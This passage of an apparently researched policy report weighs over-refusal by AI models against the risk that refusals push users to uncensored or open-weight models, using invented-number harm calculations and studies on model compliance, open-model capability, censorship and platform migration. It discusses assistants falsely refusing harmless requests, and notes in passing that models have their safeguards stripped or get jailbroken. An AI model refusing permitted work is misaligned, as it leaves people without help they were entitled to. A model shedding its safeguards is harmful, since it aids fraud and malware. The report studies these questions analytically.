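|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Usually | No |
| Cost | Yes, if the user has the hardware | No |
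| Offline use | Yes | No |
| Control over versions | Yes | No |
| Learning and tinkering | Usually, unless the hobby is removing refusals | Hardly |
| Sexual or violent fiction | Often | Partly, where the provider's rules allow the story |
| Professional work on sensitive matter | Sometimes | Yes, unless the work must also stay confidential |
| Political objection to provider control | Sometimes | Hardly |
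| Frustration with refusals | Sometimes | Yes, if the refused requests were harmless |

Over-refusal probably has only a small effect on people's choice of local models in general. Censorship accounts for about 5% of the r/LocalLLaMA passages in the six themes, and some of those passages may not come from people whose harmless requests a hosted assistant had refused.

For uncensored models, the effect could be larger, but nobody has surveyed a broad sample of their users about why they chose them. Two quantities would give an estimate:

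$$\text{removable share} = d \times f$$

Better calibration could reduce demand for uncensored models only among users who would not have chosen one without refusals, and whose refused requests a well-calibrated assistant would have answered. To take invented numbers, if refusals were decisive for 40% of users, and a quarter of those had asked for something the assistant should have answered, better calibration could remove 10% of the demand. Frustration with refusals can therefore be common even when better calibration would remove little of the demand.

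Erotica could account for much of the demand for uncensored models that would remain even if hosted assistants stopped refusing requests by mistake. Adult role-play is a common use of uncensored models, and many hosted assistants restrict it by policy, so an assistant that followed its policy perfectly could still turn these users away. A provider that allowed legal erotica for verified adults, as OpenAI once planned, might win back many more of them than one that only reduced mistaken refusals.

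Some demand for uncensored models would remain even if hosted assistants refused fewer legitimate requests. Providers have good reason to keep refusing requests for help with fraud or malware, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found some applications built for such purposes. Reducing over-refusal would mostly help people like a firewall tester or a novelist writing a murder scene. They are probably a minority of those who use uncensored models, and many of them could get an answer from another hosted assistant anyway.

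## Whether refusals move harm to less safe systems

Whether refusing harmful requests makes people safer depends on how many refused users turn to other models and how much harm they do with them. Suppose a man asks a hosted assistant to write a fake email from a bank, and it refuses. If he gives up, the refusal has prevented a fraud. If he gets the email from an uncensored model instead, the refusal has only changed which model he uses, and the first provider can no longer see what he does.

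### The argument and the reply

The displacement argument is most persuasive when it covers everything users do after leaving, as well as the refused request. On this view, each refusal prevents a little harm, but the hosted provider permanently loses the ability to watch for abuse by users who leave or to close their accounts. Someone who has set up an uncensored model can use it for every later request, including ones they would never have typed into ChatGPT. Users' downloads and subscriptions also encourage developers to make uncensored models better and easier to install, which makes them available to more dangerous people.

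Critics of other online restrictions make a similar argument. The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* compares age checks on adult websites to cookie banners, which many people click without reading. It concludes that restrictive laws often fail and may lead to more dangerous behaviour.

The usual reply is that finding, installing and learning to use another model takes effort, so someone with a passing bad idea may not bother. Those who do switch may get a weaker model that helps them less. Both points are plausible, but the effort is just as likely to deter people with harmless requests, who may then go without help they should have had.

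### When refusing reduces harm

A simple calculation shows what each side needs to be true. Suppose that every harmful request an assistant answers leads to one unit of harm. If it refuses, a share s of the people go elsewhere, and each of them does k times as much harm there. For H harmful requests,

$$\text{harm left after refusing} = H \times s \times k$$

Answering every request would have led to H units of harm, so refusing reduces harm whenever s × k is less than 1. All the numbers in this table are invented.

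| Share who go elsewhere (s) | Harm there, relative to the assistant (k) | Harm left from 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 108 |

In the second row, the uncensored model is more harmful than the assistant, but refusing still prevents 76 of the 100 units of harm because most people give up. Displacement would cancel this benefit only if nearly everyone switched to the uncensored model or the few who switched did far more harm.

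The second possibility is more plausible than it sounds, because the people who move are probably the most determined. Suppose 80 of the 100 people are casual and would do half a unit of harm each, while the 20 determined people would do three units each. The total is still 100 units. If only the determined people move, and the uncensored model makes each of them 1.2 times as harmful, 72 units of harm still occur. The share who moved is still 0.2, but k is now 3.6, because it compares the people who moved with the average person the assistant refused. A low s is therefore not reassuring without some idea of who moved.

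The calculation also assumes that everyone who stays with the assistant after a refusal gives up. Some people jailbreak it instead, and the total should include the harm they do. The total should also count only the harm a model adds. If the man could have copied a fake bank email from a website in five minutes, neither the assistant nor the uncensored model adds much.

### What false refusals add

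A false refusal prevents no harm, so any harm that results from it is a pure loss for safety. Adding this to the calculation gives

$$\text{net harm prevented} = H(1 - sk) - F \times m \times x$$

The last term is a shorter form of the earlier formula for users who leave after a false refusal. F is the number of users who get one, m is the share who start using an uncensored model because of it, and x is the average extra harm each of them then causes or suffers. The formula leaves out the value of the help that false refusals deny people, which is lost even if nobody switches models.

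Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter refuses 100 harmful requests and also turns away 1,000 people with harmless ones. If m is 0.001, one of those 1,000 people moves to a less safe system. With s at 0.2 and k at 1.2, that person would have to cause 76 units of extra harm to cancel the filter's benefit.

Suppose the provider then makes the filter stricter, so that it catches five more harmful requests but also wrongly refuses 10,000 more people. The extra refusals prevent 3.8 units of harm and move ten more people to less safe systems. If each of those ten does more than 0.38 units of extra harm there, the stricter filter increases total harm. Displacement is therefore a much better argument against tightening a filter that already catches most harmful requests than against refusing harmful requests at all.

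### How much harm another model could do

The size of k depends on the other model's capability and which requests it complies with. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat. Within that limit, the threat depends on which requests the model complies with.

Willingness is the easier of the two to test. *The Safety Divide*, a study by ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models by sending each one ten prompts, ten times each. The prompts included requests for bomb-making instructions, Holocaust denial and the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. The researchers mainly used keywords to detect refusals, harmful content and evasions, such as "for educational purposes only" followed by an answer. They combined the three rates into a score out of 100.

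Open models are not always more willing to comply than hosted ones. Among the open models that ADL ranked, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57. OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o scored 94, but its newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4. ADL suggests that GPT-5 may have scored lower because it is designed to give partial answers, which are not necessarily worse. OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 99 because it refused almost everything, and ADL left it out of most results.

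The keyword method is a bigger problem for comparing models. Words such as "weapon" and "racist" counted towards the harmful score, so a reply explaining why a claim is racist could raise it. ADL acknowledges that its method can miss context, although people also reviewed some replies.

The open models gave harmful replies to 44% of the requests for synagogue and gun-shop addresses, but the information was often wrong, so a harmful reply was not always useful. For a prompt about silencers and "ghost guns" (privately made firearms), 68% of replies were harmful. ADL tested the models as their makers released them. Someone using an uncensored version would probably get fewer refusals, but still some, since the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested declined almost a third of harmful prompts.

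In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on dangerous biochemical and cybersecurity skills. They compared the safeguarded models with versions that had the safeguards removed, and the difference grew with model size. A large uncensored model is therefore more of a concern than a small one, which may agree to everything and still be little use to a criminal.

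### How far open models trail hosted ones

The reply that refused users turn to weaker tools depends on open models staying behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

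The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by subject and by the hardware the model runs on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026. An entry from August 2025 reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

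A lag of four months, or even a year, matters only for tasks that require the newest models. Any capable model of the past few years can write a threatening letter or a fake email from a bank. For such requests k is probably close to 1, and it could be higher because an uncensored model won't discourage the user or refuse the next request.

Open models can do even some advanced harmful tasks, despite lagging behind the best closed models. In another finding on the list, from late October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The researchers gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, which cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

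The delay can still be valuable. If hosted providers refuse to help with a new kind of attack, and no open model can help with it for six months, defenders have six months to prepare. The refusals postpone some of the harm instead of preventing it, and k rises as open models catch up. Refusing such requests is therefore most useful when a capability is new.

### Alternatives that refuse too

Users who leave a cautious assistant may still not get an answer. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.3, and Chinese models often refuse questions about Chinese politics.

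Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the government had censored on social media. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations, and counted short replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals.

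The four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of questions asked in Chinese. DeepSeek, the newest of them, refused about 36%. The five models from elsewhere refused between 0% and 2.8%, and an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 refused the most among them. The Chinese models refused less often in English, but the language of the question made much less difference than where the model came from.

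Some answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models that Pan and Xu checked for accuracy.

Censorship is a likely cause, because Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict political content and the models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. But Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish this. Most of the models also date from 2023, and people can retrain open models to answer, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

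These refusals do little to reduce k, because a fraudster doesn't need to ask about Liu Xiaobo. They matter more to people with harmless questions. A student who leaves ChatGPT after it refuses a history question could end up with a model that refuses more of her questions, or that gives false answers without her noticing.

### How many people move

The studies of votes, chat logs and uncensored models do not measure s. Kireyev followed users only to their next message, and Kireyev and Vitorino only simulated where risky prompts would go. AI Dungeon's players left because of privacy concerns as well as refusals.

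But researchers have measured displacement after other online restrictions. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that Reddit had banned or restricted. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Leaders of each community set up a website and told members to move there.

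The researchers collected everything people posted in the 120 days before and after each move. The table gives their combined counts of posts and comments.

| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting on Reddit, 120 days before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site, 120 days after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts on Reddit before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts on the new site after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

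The researchers found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels who used the same name on Reddit and the replacement site, so at least 11% and 1.6% moved. Others may have changed their names, but even if everyone on the replacement sites had come from Reddit, the shares would be only 48% and 13%. Most people who had posted in these forums did not start posting on the replacement, although some may have gone to sites the study did not cover.

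The number of posts is less reassuring. The new Incels site had about an eighth as many people as the Reddit forum, but they wrote more posts than the whole forum had. The people who moved had already been the most active. Those the researchers could identify on both sites had averaged 320 posts each on Reddit, compared with 20 for all the forum's users. The invented example had the same problem, since a small share of the people accounted for most of the harm.

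Horta Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the moves reduced activity, because they compare it with the trend before the move. They fitted one line to daily posts before each move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. At the break between the lines, daily posts dropped by 55% of r/The_Donald's earlier average and 73% of r/Incels'. Activity on the new sites then grew. The fitted lines imply that, over the full 120 days, posts averaged about a quarter below the earlier trend for r/The_Donald and two-fifths below it for r/Incels.

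For r/Incels, that conclusion depends on assuming that a fast-growing forum would have kept growing at the same rate. The assumption is reasonable, but without it there is no reduction, because the raw number of posts rose.

After moving, the users whom the researchers could match posted less on average, but those from both forums became more hostile. Their use of angry, obscene and sexual words rose by 8% for r/The_Donald and 10% for r/Incels. A program that rates rudeness and disrespect classed about 32% more of the r/The_Donald users' posts as toxic than before. The corresponding rise for the r/Incels users, about 10%, could be due to chance.

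Multiplying the changes in posts and toxicity for r/The_Donald gives a rough equivalent of s × k. Just after the move, posts had fallen to 45% of their earlier level and toxicity had risen by 32%, so the product was about 0.6. Over the full 120 days, the product was close to 1, meaning little or no reduction in toxic posts. Much of the later growth probably came from the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and the protests that followed, so the lower figure may be the better guide. The higher figure shows that more extreme behaviour could easily cancel a drop in activity.

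The comparison with AI models is loose. A forum is of little use without other members, so people lose something when only part of it moves, and a small site attracts fewer newcomers. An uncensored model works equally well however many people use it. But Reddit's users lost a whole forum and had leaders to guide them to a new one, while an assistant refuses one request and leaves the user to find an alternative alone. These two differences affect s in opposite directions.

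### Searches after age checks

Age checks on pornography are closer to over-refusal in one respect, because they inconvenience many adults whom the laws are not meant to stop. From January 2023, US states began requiring websites with a lot of adult content to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest such site, complied in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states. XVideos, a Czech rival, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

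In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to study how people responded to age-verification laws. They estimated what searches in states with a law would have looked like without it, based on states that had no such law but had followed similar trends. They registered their main analysis in advance and repeated it using many other reasonable methods. The table shows the changes over the three months after the laws took effect. The last figure comes from their preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025).

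| Search term | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| Porn | +4.3% |

A VPN (virtual private network) makes a visitor seem to be somewhere else, so people can use one to reach Pornhub without an age check.

The first two rows don't show whether nearly everyone who left Pornhub moved to XVideos, because Google scales each term to its own peak and the percentages can't be subtracted from each other. If Pornhub had started with 100 searches and XVideos with 50, Pornhub would lose 51 and XVideos would gain 24, about half as many. If both had started at 100, XVideos would gain 48, nearly as many as Pornhub lost. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell, but the searches alone can't establish that, and searches for pornography in general rose slightly.

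Searches are also only an indirect measure of visits, although the preprint found that the two rose and fell together closely for both sites. VPN users may appear to be searching from another state, which would make the drop in Pornhub searches look larger than it was.

One of the two responses may last longer than the other. A similar study from the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, found that the rise in searches for VPNs lasted about 20 weeks, while the rise in searches for "free porn" showed no sign of fading.

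Britain's experience with age checks, which became compulsory on 25 July 2025, suggests that many people comply. Jain, in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that the number of daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to 1.5 million in mid-August, then fell to 900,000 by November. About 70% of the initial increase had disappeared within four months. Some people may have tired of VPNs and accepted the checks, but others may have found sites without them.

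Visits to popular pornography sites dropped sharply as soon as the UK's age checks began, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports that Pornhub put its own loss at 77%. Pornhub's owner said people were moving to sites that ignored the law, though a company losing visitors to such rivals has an interest in saying so.

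Other figures support both sides. *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), by the child protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation, reports that 45% of the 1,397 pornography users in a poll had visited sites without proper age checks. Some of them may have used those sites before the law or continued to use others too, so this isn't the share who moved. *Online Safety Act, VPNs and age verification*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a report of five million extra age checks a day, from a trade association for the companies that sell the checks. That figure suggests that most people don't try to avoid them.

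These studies probably overestimate s. Another pornography site is free, one search away and about as good as the one it replaces, while an uncensored model may take some effort to set up and may give worse answers. Age checks also require people to show identification to a pornography site, which is a stronger reason to leave than a refused request. Most of the people counted were adults looking for something legal, so the figures are a better guide to how harmless users respond to a barrier than to what a fraudster does after a refusal.

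### Measuring displacement directly

Researchers could estimate s for AI models by recruiting volunteers who let a program record their AI conversations and the websites they visit. Some market research companies already record web visits this way. The researchers would count how many people used an uncensored service or downloaded an uncensored model in the month after an assistant refused their harmful requests. Some people would have tried an uncensored model anyway, so the researchers would compare this group with people whose similar requests were answered, as Kireyev did with near-identical prompts.

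The same panel could measure m, the share of falsely refused users who take up an uncensored model, and those users should be easier to recruit. People planning serious crimes are unlikely to volunteer, so the estimate of s would mostly describe casual users. For determined users, the best evidence may be on computers that police seize, which could show whether an offender had tried a hosted assistant first. But those records would never include people who gave up after a refusal, so they could help estimate k but not s.
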